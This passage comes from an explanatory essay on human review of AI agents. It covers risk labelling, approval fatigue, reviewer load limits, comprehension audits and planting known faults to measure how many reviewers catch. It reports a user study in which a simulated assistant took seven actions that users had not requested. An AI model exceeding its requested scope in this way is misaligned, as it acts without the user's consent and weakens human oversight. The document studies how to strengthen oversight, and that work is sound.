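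People don't agree on what is risky. Turan had a model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. It labeled 87 safe as the "pragmatic" reviewer but only 45 as the "cautious" one. A company has to settle such differences before a program can rank actions by risk, preferably by considering how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could undo it. Exceptions are also a useful signal, as Böckeler found when she reviewed her agent's code.

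Past approvals are a poor guide to what reviewers would allow if they checked carefully. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A system that learned from those clicks would treat them as permission even when the reviewer was just tired.

A limit on escalations also needs a rule for the changes beyond it. If they go ahead without review, oversight is weakest when the agents are busiest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer and, when the queue exceeds it, slowing the agents down, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers. With twenty rules and one reviewer, the agents would have to cut their output from 200 changes a day to about 88. OpenAI's team avoided such a queue by keeping few merge gates, but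 that depends on mistakes being easy to undo.

Improving the checkers has fewer drawbacks than slowing the agents. If each of the twenty rules escalated 1% of changes instead of 3%, the reviewer would receive about 36 changes a day, which is within the limit. An overseer who wants to add rules could therefore start by reducing false alarms from the existing ones.

Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant. It took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who had to review all 18 blocked 60% of those seven. For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and left ten for the user, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 54% of the seven.

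A third group wrote its own rules in advance, but chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and blocked only 40%. Participants in each group spent an average of only about two minutes on permissions, including any time writing rules, so fatigue probably explains little of this. Participants may also have welcomed some of the unrequested actions, since nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Even so, people need to know what to look for as well as have enough time to review.

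### Testing the reviewers

Checking a sample of work is one way to find out whether people still understand what they approve. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors pick important pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they couldn't explain a piece, its development would stop until they could. This strict rule tests people instead of code, and agents can't do the work of complying with it. It takes expert time, but only for the selected pieces.

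An overseer can also test reviewers by planting known faults in their queue, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends. One planted fault per working day gives about 20 results a month. If reviewers catch 12, their true catch rate is probably between 40% and 80%. That estimate is imprecise, but it is better than judging reviewers by how confident they feel. Someone has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove any that reviewers miss, so that none end up in the finished product.

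Seeing their results may also help reviewers. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how well their first three solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the gain. If reviewers' results get worse after the overseer adds a rule, they probably have too much to read, and the overseer should cut escalations or add reviewers before adding another rule.
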